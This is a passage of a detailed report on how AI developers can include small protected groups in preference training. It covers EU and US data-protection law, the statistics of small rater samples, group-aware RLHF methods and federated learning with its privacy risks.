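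The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German summary, describes that position's exception for sensitive data. The exception allows such data in the training material only if they are incidental and residual and the developer did not collect them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them. If that is technically impossible, the company must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

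So the exception would help a company that scrapes millions of web pages, some of which happen to include posts by people with a rare disease. It would not help a developer that invites those people to rate answers and records their diagnosis, because that is deliberate collection. The exception could even make the group less visible, because a developer that searched its data for health information in order to comply would have to delete the patients' accounts of their illness where it could. A rater who mentions a diagnosis unprompted might also come under the exception, but the developer could not keep that remark as a label.

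The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged. In June, its presidency had argued that a definition tied to what each organisation can find out would fragment the application of the GDPR and make supervision harder. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, had already welcomed the removal of the Commission's change from an early draft. But a new Article 25a in the Council's text would write much of the 2025 ruling on coded data into the GDPR. According to KIberblick, coded data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone from them, but would become personal again if that party passed them to someone who can. A contractor processing data on another organisation's behalf would always remain bound by the GDPR. An outside laboratory might therefore receive coded ratings from a large group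 more easily, but a very small group would gain less because its members are easier to recognise.

The most contested provision is Article 88bis of the Council's text, which would allow companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. noyb, Max Schrems's organisation, calls this a "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It argues that the change would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including chats and social media posts from decades ago, and that the article's safeguards merely repeat existing duties. The European Trade Union Committee for Education objects in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that technology companies could exploit students' and teachers' data.

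KIberblick interprets the article more mildly, because developers already rely on legitimate interest, though lawyers dispute whether they may, and would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people whose data they use. The reference to Article 6 does seem to require this weighing. But noyb's worry has some basis. In June the presidency left such an article out of its draft, partly because singling out AI could prejudge the outcome of the weighing in particular cases. The article returned under the Irish presidency. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities also saw no need for the article and wanted the scope of the exception for residual sensitive data to be clearer.

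Supporters stress costs and competition. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who expects the whole package to cut compliance costs and encourage innovation. The narrower exception also has a practical argument in its favor. Nobody can remove every mention of an illness or a religion from a huge collection of text, so a ban without any such exception would leave developers at constant legal risk even when they tried to comply. This argument does not depend on accepting Article 88bis.

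Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The German government had earlier proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR, so it was hardly voting for stricter privacy.

The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. A joint draft report by two of its committees in June largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members then tabled more than 1,500 amendments. The two members in charge disagree sharply, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The Social Democrat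 Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. The final wording could therefore differ a good deal from the Council's.

### How American rules differ

American privacy rules depend much more on who holds the data. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors who handle patient data for them. It would stop a hospital from simply giving a developer a list of patients with a rare disease, but it normally does not apply to a developer that asks raters about their own health.

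HIPAA also has a more mechanical test for de-identified data. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and small geographic areas, and share the rest if it does not actually know that someone could be identified from it. The diagnosis can stay, so a record of a rare disease may pass this test and still count as personal data in Europe.

A federal online privacy rule requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's data. When the Federal Trade Commission revised the rule in 2025, it said that disclosing a child's data to another company to train AI requires separate parental consent.

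State laws fill some of the gaps, but unevenly. Virginia's privacy law requires consent for processing sensitive data, which it defines to expressly include citizenship and immigration status, unlike Article 9. But it does not protect people acting in a commercial or employment context, which may exclude paid raters. California gives residents the right to limit how businesses use their sensitive data, but does not generally require consent beforehand. Washington's health data law covers companies that HIPAA does not, and requires consent to collect more data than a requested service needs.

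### What a developer may do in the European Union

The table covers special category data under the law as of December 2026. "Without consent" does not include the permission for bias testing, which has its own column.

| Planned use | With explicit consent | Without consent | For bias testing only (Article 4a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask raters about membership and record it | Yes | Generally no; national research law may allow it | Yes, if strictly necessary to find or correct a serious bias |
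| Train a model on members' preferences | Yes, if the consent covers training | Generally no | Only to correct a serious bias, not to learn preferences in general |
| Keep labelled records for later models | Yes, if the consent covers it and until the rater withdraws | Generally no | No; delete them once the bias is corrected |
| Share labelled records with another laboratory | Yes, if the consent covers it | Only if the data are anonymous | No |
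| Infer membership from users' chats | Yes, if users agreed to that use | Generally no | Possibly, if no other data would do |
| Train on scraped text that happens to mention members' health | Yes, but rarely practical | Disputed; the Council's text would allow residual data, with a duty to delete what is found | Not designed for this |
| Use anonymous results from a group discussion | Yes | Yes, once the results are anonymous, though holding the discussion may need consent | Yes; consider these before using sensitive data |

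## How much preference data does a small group need?

Collecting more data from everyone does not by itself make an ordinary reward model serve a small group better. Suppose that a group makes up 0.5% of the population, and that 10% of its members prefer answer A to answer B, compared with 80% of everyone else. In a pool that mirrors the population, 79.65% of raters choose A, which gives A a reward 1.36 higher than B's under the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference would be 1.39 if the pool included no members of the group and −2.20 if it included only members. Another million judgements in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 1.36 more precise. B would receive the higher reward only if members made up more than about 43% of the pool.

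Averaging preferences would cause the problem even if every rater answered without error. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports a controlled, noise-free test in which training separately on each kind of preference raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

### How many members it takes

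For a single question, a few members can be enough. The table gives the number of randomly chosen members who must answer for a 95% chance that most of them choose what most of the group prefers.

| Share of the group that prefers B | Members needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |

The number of respondents needed does not depend on the group's share of the population, and it depends little on the group's absolute size unless the group is tiny. To estimate a percentage to within 10 points, a researcher needs about 96 respondents from a country of millions, 93 from a people of 3,000, and 65 from a community of 200, which is about a third of its members.

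The seven or eight group members expected in a pool like PRISM's could therefore reveal a strong and widely shared preference, if someone knew who they were and asked them all the same question. But PRISM's participants each held their own conversations, so any group members among them judged different answers.

Asking each member more questions helps less than one might expect. Suppose 60 members make 25 comparisons each, and a researcher wants to know how often members choose the plainer of two answers. Someone who likes plain answers will choose them again and again, so the 1,500 comparisons are not independent. Statisticians describe this with a within-person correlation ρ, which is 0 if a person's answers are no more alike than those of different members, and 1 if each person always answers the same way. For n people who make m comparisons each, the effective sample size, meaning the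 number of independent comparisons that would give the same precision, is

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the 1,500 comparisons are worth about 259 independent ones. Doubling the number of questions each member answers raises this only to 278, while doubling the number of members raises it to 517. However many questions they answer, sixty members can't provide the equivalent of more than 300 independent comparisons, and eight members can't provide more than 40.

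The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and the true figure will vary with the question. By the formula with 0.2, if eight members each made 67 comparisons, the median in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, their comparisons would be equivalent to about 38 independent ones. If they each made 19, the median in PRISM, the equivalent would be 33. The extra comparisons cover more topics, but they add little to what a researcher can learn about a taste that members share.

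### Giving members more weight

A developer can also count each member's judgements several times. If eight of 1,500 raters are members and each gets a weight of ten, they make up 5.1% of the weighted pool, and the reward gap in the example falls from 1.36 to 1.18. The model still gives A the higher reward, and each member would need a weight of about 140 to reverse that.

Unequal weights make the results noisier. The usual formula for effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If the eight members each get a weight of 10, the 1,500 raters are equivalent to about 1,078 equally weighted ones. With a weight of 140, they are equivalent to about 43, and one careless member would count as much as 140 other raters. The estimate of what members want rests on eight people in either case. (Federated systems face the same trade-off when deciding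 how much weight to give each data holder's results.) A weight as large as 140 would also impose the members' choice on everyone. That may be reasonable for a question about the illness that mostly members ask, but it is hard to defend for general questions.

Weighting raters to match a census does even less for this group, because eight in 1,500 is already slightly more than its share of the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* tested this kind of correction on PRISM. The researchers used sortition, the lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 raters who roughly matched the US population on seven traits, including ethnicity, religion and age. The lottery maximizes the lowest chance of selection any rater has, which protects people with rare combinations of traits. The researchers trained one model on the panel's ratings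 alone and another on the ratings of all 1,394 raters, weighted by each rater's chance of selection.

To compare the models, the researchers used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write for an earlier study. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed these principles. With the largest model tested, the panel version beat the version trained equally on all comparisons 61.8% of the time, although it had learned from only a tenth as many comparisons. The weighted version won only 52% of the time. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a later account of the work, adds a second dataset and finds that the benefit depends on the data, with weighting more competitive where selecting a panel would discard a lot of good data.

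The principles came from the American public as a whole, so these results do not show whether any small group was better off. (Only 56 of the 145 panel members belonged to PRISM's American sample.) The quotas would not help a very small group either. They allowed each category to deviate from its population share by a tenth, so a group making up half a percent of the population would need between 0.65 and 0.80 of a person on a panel of 145. If the researchers rounded this range outward, a panel with no one from the group would meet the quota. They set no quotas for people who had answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say".

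### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group its own reward model and then tune the language model for whichever group is worst off. For a language model π and groups g, they solve

maximise over π: the minimum over g of [average r_g − τ × KL(π, earlier model)]

This objective does not depend on group size, so a half-percent group could in principle count as much as the majority. If the raters have no group labels, an algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats both steps.

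Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model must fail some groups. If a group makes up a share η of the raters, the distance between the pooled model's parameters and the group's own is at least

ε × (1 − η) / 4D

Here D limits the size of the numbers that describe an answer, and ε measures how distinctive the group is, meaning how much further its preferences are from a comparison group's than any third group's are. As the group shrinks from 20% of raters to 0.5%, the factor 1 − η rises only from 0.80 to 0.995, so once a group is small, this lower limit depends much more on how unusual its preferences are than on its exact share.

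In a simulation, GPT-4 played two sets of raters with different preferences. When the sets were equally large, a single reward model correctly predicted the second set's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first set was twice as large as the second, accuracy on the second set fell to 48.8%, about chance, and when it was ten times as large, accuracy was 42%.

The evidence for the MaxMin remedy is weaker. Judged by the second set's preferences, the MaxMin model beat the untuned model in 60% of comparisons. A model tuned with a single reward won 52% when trained on equal amounts of data from both sets, and 45% when trained on ten-to-one data. The MaxMin model also seems to have learned from equal amounts, so the fair difference is about 8 points, measured on only 50 test prompts.

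A separate reward model also has only the group's own data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) cites an error bound that grows roughly with √(d/N_g), where d is the number of parameters and N_g the number of comparisons from the group, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data. If 1,500 raters make 25 comparisons each and eight of them belong to the group, the group supplies 200 comparisons and everyone else supplies 37,300. The bound on the group's error is then about 14 times as large as the bound for everyone else. The smallest version of GPT-2, which Mukherjee and colleagues used for some of their reward models, represents each text as 768 numbers, and 200 comparisons cannot determine a separate weight for each.

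In a repeat of one of the MaxMin experiments, a model completed film reviews for a majority that likes positive reviews and a minority that likes short ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before the method served it roughly as well as the majority.

We also cannot tell from raters' choices which group is worst off, because those choices depend only on differences between rewards and so do not determine each group's overall reward level. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, under mild conditions, only a fixed weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this problem. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid it by restricting the form of the reward function so that reward levels become comparable. This lets them calculate which group has the lowest reward, but it does not measure which group is really worse off.

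### Borrowing from other people's judgements

Members of a small group probably want much the same from a chatbot as everyone else, such as correct and clear answers. *SharedRep-RLHF* uses this overlap. It writes a group's reward parameters θ_g as

θ_g = B × w_g

Each column of the matrix B represents a taste that several groups may share, and w_g holds the group's weights on these tastes. The weights sum to one. Everyone's data help to estimate B, so the members' own data are mainly needed to estimate the weights. With two columns, one for brevity and one for cheerfulness, a single number would describe the group, because a 30% weight on brevity would imply a 70% weight on cheerfulness.

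Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for every group that shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size. This cannot be right for each group separately, because the bound would also cover a group with no data, whose weights can't be estimated from the dataset. The proof in their extended version replaces a total over all groups with the error for one group, which a small group's data do not justify. More plausibly, the error in B shrinks as the whole dataset grows, and the error in a group's weights shrinks as that group's own data grow. That would still be a large gain, because there are few weights to estimate.

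The experiments compare each tuned model with one trained on the groups' true rewards. The table shows how often the tuned model's answer scored higher by the minority's standards. In the mathematics task, the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority wanted solutions that proceed through guiding questions.

| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
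|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | no figures | no figures | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The advertised gain of "up to 20%" is the 20-point difference in mathematics with a 5% minority. MaxMin did much better on that task with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, so an unlucky training run probably explains part of the gain. MaxMin was ahead at 15% and 20%. In a third task, ordinary dialogue, SharedRep gained only 1 to 2 points.

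It is also unclear how much the groups shared. Each experiment had two groups, and B had 2 or 16 columns, so the formula did not force any sharing because B could have stored each group's preferences in a separate column. The benefit may have come from training both reward models through the same layer.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes a small add-on model that predicts how a group will answer new questions from its answers to a few others. During training, the add-on is given part of each group's survey results and has to predict the rest. It can then make predictions for a new group from a few of that group's results, without retraining. Its predictions matched the survey results better than those of the best alternative, by an average of 7.1% across 22 American demographic groups and 8.4% across 14 countries.

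The method reduces the number of questions needed more than the number of people who must answer them. Each example is the percentage of a group that chose an answer, and the data came from large surveys. With eight respondents, the standard error of such a percentage can reach 18 points. But a patients' association could run its own survey and share only the percentages. The method also predicted individuals' answers better than the alternatives did, so it might work with noisier input, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it on a very small group.

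### What anonymous judgements cannot reveal

Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about the raters, no method can reliably rank answers by average reward, however much preference data it has. Average reward takes into account how strongly people feel. In an invented example, everyone in one population chooses A over B 55% of the time, and the average reward gap is 0.20 in A's favor. In another population, 80% of people choose A 68.5% of the time and the other 20% choose it only 1% of the time. A again wins 55% of comparisons, but the minority's strong dislike moves the average gap to −0.30, so B has the higher average reward. Anonymous data from the two populations would look the same, so a developer could not tell from them which answer has the higher average reward.

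Knowing which judgments came from the same person helps a great deal, even if the developer doesn't know who that person is. Suppose each person judges two pairs of this kind. In the first population, 30% of people choose A both times, and in the second, 38% do. The developer can use this percentage to estimate how much people differ and correct the training for it. In a small simulation with three types of user, this correction moved the model towards the answers with the highest average reward.

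The improvement can be measured more directly when every type of user judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with three artificial types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length texts. Using only the judgements on which all three types agreed raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and a directly tuned model's from 67.4% to 71.7%. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, any direct tuning method that reliably finds the best model must discard the disagreements. The disagreements are the most informative comparisons for a small group, so it makes more sense to train separate reward models and average them afterwards, as they suggest.

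Linking judgements is not enough to find the half-percent group. In the running example, its presence raises the share of raters who choose A twice from 63.4% to 63.7%. That is about four more people in a pool of 1,500, but chance typically shifts the number by about 19, and any noise added for privacy would hide the difference further. The clustering algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues found groups without labels, but among 60 simulated raters split into two equal groups. To learn what eight members out of 1,500 want, a researcher needs to know who they are, or at least which records are theirs.

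Knowing the average reward would not by itself protect members either. In the running example, B would have the higher average only if members disliked A about 200 times as strongly as other people like it. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight, which would again require group labels. Labels would also let a developer build a version of the model for members and leave everyone else's unchanged.

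### Preferences that nobody else has

Borrowing other people's preference data works worst where a group differs most from everyone else. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) give guarantees for learning individual preferences from shared data, but these assume that raters are diverse enough to provide information about every feature that matters to any of them. Suppose members of a small Indigenous people do not want a chatbot to name the recently dead, and no other rater minds. Other people's comparisons can help the model learn that members like clear answers, but not how much they mind the dead being named. A method that keeps only a few shared tastes may drop that feature altogether.

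Borrowing can even reverse a preference that the group's own data show clearly. Liu and colleagues connect the problem of differing raters to hierarchical models, which statisticians use to estimate many groups at once. In a simple version, the estimate for a group lies between its own result and the population's, and the group's own result gets the weight

t² / (t² + s²)

where t is the typical difference between a group and the population, and s is the standard error of the group's own result. Suppose that one of eight members chooses A. Their own reward gap is −1.95, with a standard error of 1.07. If groups typically differ from the population by 0.5, the members' result gets a weight of only 18%, and the combined estimate is 0.79 in A's favor, although seven of the eight chose B. If 80 members answer and ten choose A, the weight rises to 69% and the estimate becomes −0.90.

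This method is sensible for most groups, because a surprising result from eight people is often a fluke. But it makes its largest errors for groups whose preferences really are unusual, and a developer who checks only the average error across groups will not notice. Developers can reduce these errors by recruiting more members of those groups or by asking members about the preferences that other people's data do not cover.

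It is hard to tell from the experiments how often this happens with real people, because their minorities are artificial. In the film-review test of *SharedRep-RLHF*, a computer labelled the data by formula. The majority cared only about brevity, while the minority gave brevity a weight of 30% and a positive tone 70%, so the two groups shared a taste by design. Every simulated member of a group also followed the same formula, whereas real members disagree, which makes a small sample less informative. The smallest minority made up 1% of the data, twice the share of the half-percent group. In the dialogue task, which used 10,000 prompts, that was about 100 comparisons, and SharedRep gained only one percentage point. A more convincing test would recruit several hundred members of a real small group, train on the judgements of eight, and check the predictions against the judgements of the rest.

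## Can federated learning include people whose data must stay where they are?

Federated learning lets a group take part in training without handing over its records. The holder of the records, called a client, keeps them and sends only computed results to a central server, so a developer never needs a copy of a list of patients or migrants. But the method does not enlarge a small sample, and the results can still reveal something about the people in the records.

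In ordinary federated learning, the server sends every client the same model. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns the changed parameters, and the server averages them and sends out the result. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, trained a preference predictor this way. The predictor, which is the add-on model from group preference optimisation, uses a few of a group's answers to predict how the group will answer a new question. Each client was a country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. They trained the predictor on 60 per cent of the countries and tested it on the rest.

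The federated predictor scored about 4% higher on alignment in the test countries than a predictor trained on pooled data, so keeping the data apart did not reduce accuracy here. It also converged after 634 rounds instead of 1,180, which Srewa and colleagues describe as 46% faster. But each client trained for six local epochs in every round, so training probably took more computation in total.

The server weighted each country by the size of its dataset, which would give a small group little influence. If everyone made the same number of comparisons, eight people in a pool of 1,500 would together have about 0.5% of the weight.

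### One round of APPA

A predictor like this can take the place of a reward model. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) use it to tune a language model in repeated rounds:

1. The server has the language model answer a batch of questions and sends the answers to every group's client.
2. Each client shows the predictor a few of its group's own survey answers and uses the prediction to score every model answer between 0 and 1.
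3. The clients return the scores and keep the survey data.
4. The server combines the scores into one reward per answer and updates the model, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the earlier version.

If the groups' scores are already almost equal, the server simply averages them. Otherwise, for N groups with scores r_g and weights α_g, it uses

reward = log( (1/N) × Σ exp(α_g × r_g) )

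The weights depend on how well the model has served each group so far. The server keeps a running average h_g of each group's scores, made up of 80% of the old value and 20% of the latest round's mean, and calculates

α_g = exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1) / Σ_k exp((1 − h_k) / 0.1)

A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one, with the largest number getting the largest weight. Applying it to 1 − h_g gives the worst-served group the most weight. A group whose history h_g is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the other's weight.

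Suppose there are three groups, and the model has produced two answers to a question.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Plain average | APPA reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | | |
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 | | |
| Score for answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.733 | 0.204 |
| Score for answer B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.254 |

The server first measures how equal the scores are with a fairness index, 1 / (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. The index is 0.949 for answer A and 1 for answer B. The average, 0.974, is below the threshold of 0.99, so the server uses the weights. For A, the three exponentials are 1.094, 1.140 and 1.445, and the logarithm of their mean, 1.226, is 0.204. Plain averaging would favour A, but APPA favours B because the third group prefers B.

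If every answer in the next round scores 0.7 with all three groups, the histories move to 0.78, 0.74 and 0.62. The third group's weight falls from 74% to 67%, because its extra weight shrinks as it catches up with the other groups.

The formula does not depend on group size, which is its main attraction for a small group. If 30 groups each have a history of 0.85 and the half-percent group has one of 0.60, that group gets 29% of the total weight. But all the groups share one model, so giving a small group a large weight lets a few people change what everyone gets, as does weighting individual raters heavily.

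### What the experiments found

The reported tests used multiple-choice survey questions, such as whether Germany has too much or too little influence in the European Union. In one task the model estimated what share of a "typical group" would choose each option, and in the other it ranked the options by popularity. The prompt did not name a group, so the same answer had to suit every group.

Srewa and colleagues tested three small models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the ranking score of the worst-served group. With four options, a ranking earns 0.4 for placing the most popular option correctly, 0.3 for the second, 0.2 for the third and 0.1 for the fourth. A random ranking scores 0.25 on average. "Minimum" means using only the lowest group score as the reward.

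| Groups | Model | Untuned | Averaging | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US demographics | Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US demographics | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US demographics | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

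The advertised improvement of "up to 28%" over averaging comes from the first row of the table. There, averaging left the worst-served country worse off than before tuning, so APPA's gain over the untuned model is only 6%. Among American demographic groups, APPA beat averaging by 2% to 10%. For Gemma and Qwen, it left the worst-served of these groups slightly worse off than it had been after an initial round of training on the most common survey answers.

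*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, casts more doubt on the size of the gain. It compared minimum, maximum, average and adaptive rules on Gemma-2-2B with the same country surveys. The rules hardly differed at estimating shares. On the ranking task, the adaptive rule had a higher average score than the averaging rule (0.61 against 0.58) but a lower score for the worst-served country (0.45 against 0.47). The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but its table lists that figure as the average.

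The adaptive rule's worst-group score was almost the same in both studies, at 0.45 and 0.461. Its 28% advantage in the second study arose because averaging scored only 0.359 there, compared with 0.47 in the first. The studies used different settings, including a learning rate for the initial training that was ten times lower in the second, so the benefit of adaptive weights may depend heavily on such choices.

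One test by other researchers had mixed results. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) applied a version of the adaptive rule to questions about images, with different kinds of task as the clients. The model tuned with this rule answered 48% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 63% for ordinary federated averaging and 62% for the untuned model. On open-ended questions, an AI judge rated the adaptive rule far above federated averaging.

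None of these experiments included a small protected group. The American groups were broad, such as Protestants, Republicans and people living in the South. Of the eight groups that Srewa and colleagues plotted for Gemma, APPA served men worst.

The scores also measure agreement with the predictor instead of with people. Many countries had no answers to some of the survey questions, so the researchers used the predictor's output as the correct answer in both training and testing. If the predictor is wrong about a group, the model learns the error and gets a high score for it. This matters most when a group has a preference, such as the rule against naming the recently dead, that no group in the predictor's training data shares.

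### One client per person or one per group

In APPA, a whole group is a single client. A patients' association, for instance, could hold its members' answers and run the predictor. No individual record would leave the association, but the server receives the group's scores by design, so whoever runs it can find out what the group as a whole thinks about every question asked. Members may want the developer to know how they like medical advice worded, but not what they think of the police.

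A group's scores can also expose individuals if they come from only a few people. If one of eight members leaves, the percentage choosing an answer can change by as much as 12.5 points, and a score based on it may change too. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* tested whether an attacker who saw only scores could tell which examples a client had trained on, and the attacks did no better than guessing. That is encouraging, but the test used large image datasets, so the result may not hold for opinions from a group of eight.

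The alternative is to make each person's phone or computer a client. Then nobody has to hold the group's data, and members don't have to tell anyone they belong to it. But the server treats them like everyone else, so the majority dominates the shared model.

In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 people in four groups with different tastes. The simulated people trained a shared reward model for 200 rounds, and then each adapted it to their own judgements in ten short steps. With ten people in each group, the adapted models predicted 93% of choices correctly. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, accuracy fell to 62%, because the shared model had been fitted so strongly to the majority's taste that ten steps could not undo it. After 400 rounds, accuracy recovered to 91%, so the imbalance mostly slowed learning.

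A group that makes up five of 40 people still has 25 times the share of the half-percent group. Each training round used five people. If a developer drew five people at random each round from a pool of 1,500 that included eight group members, those members would fill only about 11 of the 2,000 places over 400 rounds.

Kim and colleagues correct the imbalance by grouping people by which of several models best predicts their choices, then drawing evenly from each group. This raised accuracy after 200 rounds from 62% to 92%. Among 34 real raters of text summaries, the gain was only about 1.4 points (from 63.0% to 64.4%). That figure comes from a single run, in which results varied by several points from rater to rater.

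The correction requires the server to know which group each device is in, so that it can draw evenly from them. If one group happened to consist of protected people, such as those with a certain illness, the server would hold a label that none of them had chosen to give. That label could fall under the GDPR's ban, which also covers facts that can be inferred. With only four groups, though, the half-percent population would more likely be placed in a larger one.

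A single person also provides very little data. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that tries to infer each user's taste from a few comparisons can make the same uninformative guess for everyone. Its method stabilises the guess by borrowing from users with similar tastes, so it helps least when no such users take part.

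Another approach keeps the unusual part of a person's preferences out of the shared model. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026), each client trains a small add-on called an adapter, which never leaves the client, and sends only its changes to the shared base model. A patients' association could use the same design to give its members their own version of the model, if it had enough judgements to train the adapter.

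### Secure aggregation and the need for extra weight

Secure aggregation lets a server calculate the sum of the clients' contributions without seeing any single one. Suppose clients A, B and C want to add 4, 7 and 2. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. With secrets of 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 31 for B and C, the clients send:

- A: 4 + 50 + 20 = 74
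- B: 7 − 50 + 31 = −12
- C: 2 − 20 − 31 = −49

The secrets cancel, and the server gets the correct total of 13. Real systems use very large random numbers and can still recover the sum if a client disconnects.

The sum of the clients' updates can still reveal information about individual clients. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, proved that, under certain conditions, the amount it can reveal about one client in a round is roughly inversely proportional to the number of clients. In their tests on images, this amount fell below 5% of the information in a batch of training data once 20 clients took part, but it grew with the number of rounds. The proof assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution. A group with unusual preferences breaks that assumption, so the other clients' updates may hide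 its data less well.

Secure aggregation cannot hide a client's contribution if too few honest clients remain. With two clients, each can subtract its own contribution from the published total to find the other's. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) points out that some faster protocols that add up contributions in small batches expose part of a client's update if everyone else in its batch drops out. A federation of a few patients' associations would be vulnerable to the same problem.

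Secure aggregation also conflicts with APPA, whose server needs each group's scores to work out which group is worst off and give it extra weight. With secure aggregation, the server would receive only a total.

*FairFed* (2021), a method for making federated models fairer, offers a partial solution. Each client compares its results with the overall ones, calculates its weight with the server's help, and multiplies its update by that weight before the secure sum. APPA could in principle do something similar, because its formulas consist of sums, but Srewa and colleagues did not test this. Each group could keep its own history, use one secure sum to get the total needed for its weight, and contribute exp(α_g × r_g) to another.

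Nobody could still check whether a group was entitled to its weight. A group or client that lowered its history by 0.2, deliberately or by mistake, would multiply its weight relative to the others by 7.4. Giving a group extra weight would also partly undo the protection of hiding it among others, because the total would depend more on its scores. In the worked example, the third group's scores have about ten times as much influence on the reward for answer A as the first group's.

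### What can leak from data that stay put

A model update can reveal a preference directly. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that an update from a single comparison makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and that swapping the two reverses the update's direction. Anyone who knows the question and both answers can therefore tell from the update which answer was preferred. Averaging many comparisons makes this harder, but it gives little protection to a member who judged only a few.

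The finished model can leak text as well. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four clients that trained Llama models on emails. Acting as a dishonest client that sees only the shared model, the researchers gave the model the first 80% of an email and asked for the rest. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the ending almost perfectly for about 1.5% of emails, and the smallest model did so less often. Comparing the shared model before and after a round of training made the attack stronger. The defences the researchers tried reduced the leakage but also made the model worse.

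They trained models to reproduce text, not to predict ratings, so the percentages may not carry over to preference data. But a client that trains a language model on members' conversations faces a similar risk, and 1.5% of a few hundred conversations is still several. APPA avoids most of this risk during tuning, because clients return scores instead of updates. Clients do send updates earlier, when they train the predictor.

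AEPD's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a guide from Spain's data protection regulator, warns against assuming that updates or the resulting models are anonymous. It also says that processing data locally still requires a legal basis. An association that records its members' diagnoses therefore needs an exception to Article 9 even if the records never leave its computer. In Britain, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) recommends checking whether an attacker could observe a single client's update, and adding other protections if the shared information could identify people. One such protection is differential privacy, which adds noise and so weakens a small group's already limited evidence.

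Even when data is stored locally, someone must collect the group's judgements, keep them secure and decide who may use them. A small association may have less protection against theft than a large company, and a thief would get the membership list along with the preferences.

### Federated projects in health

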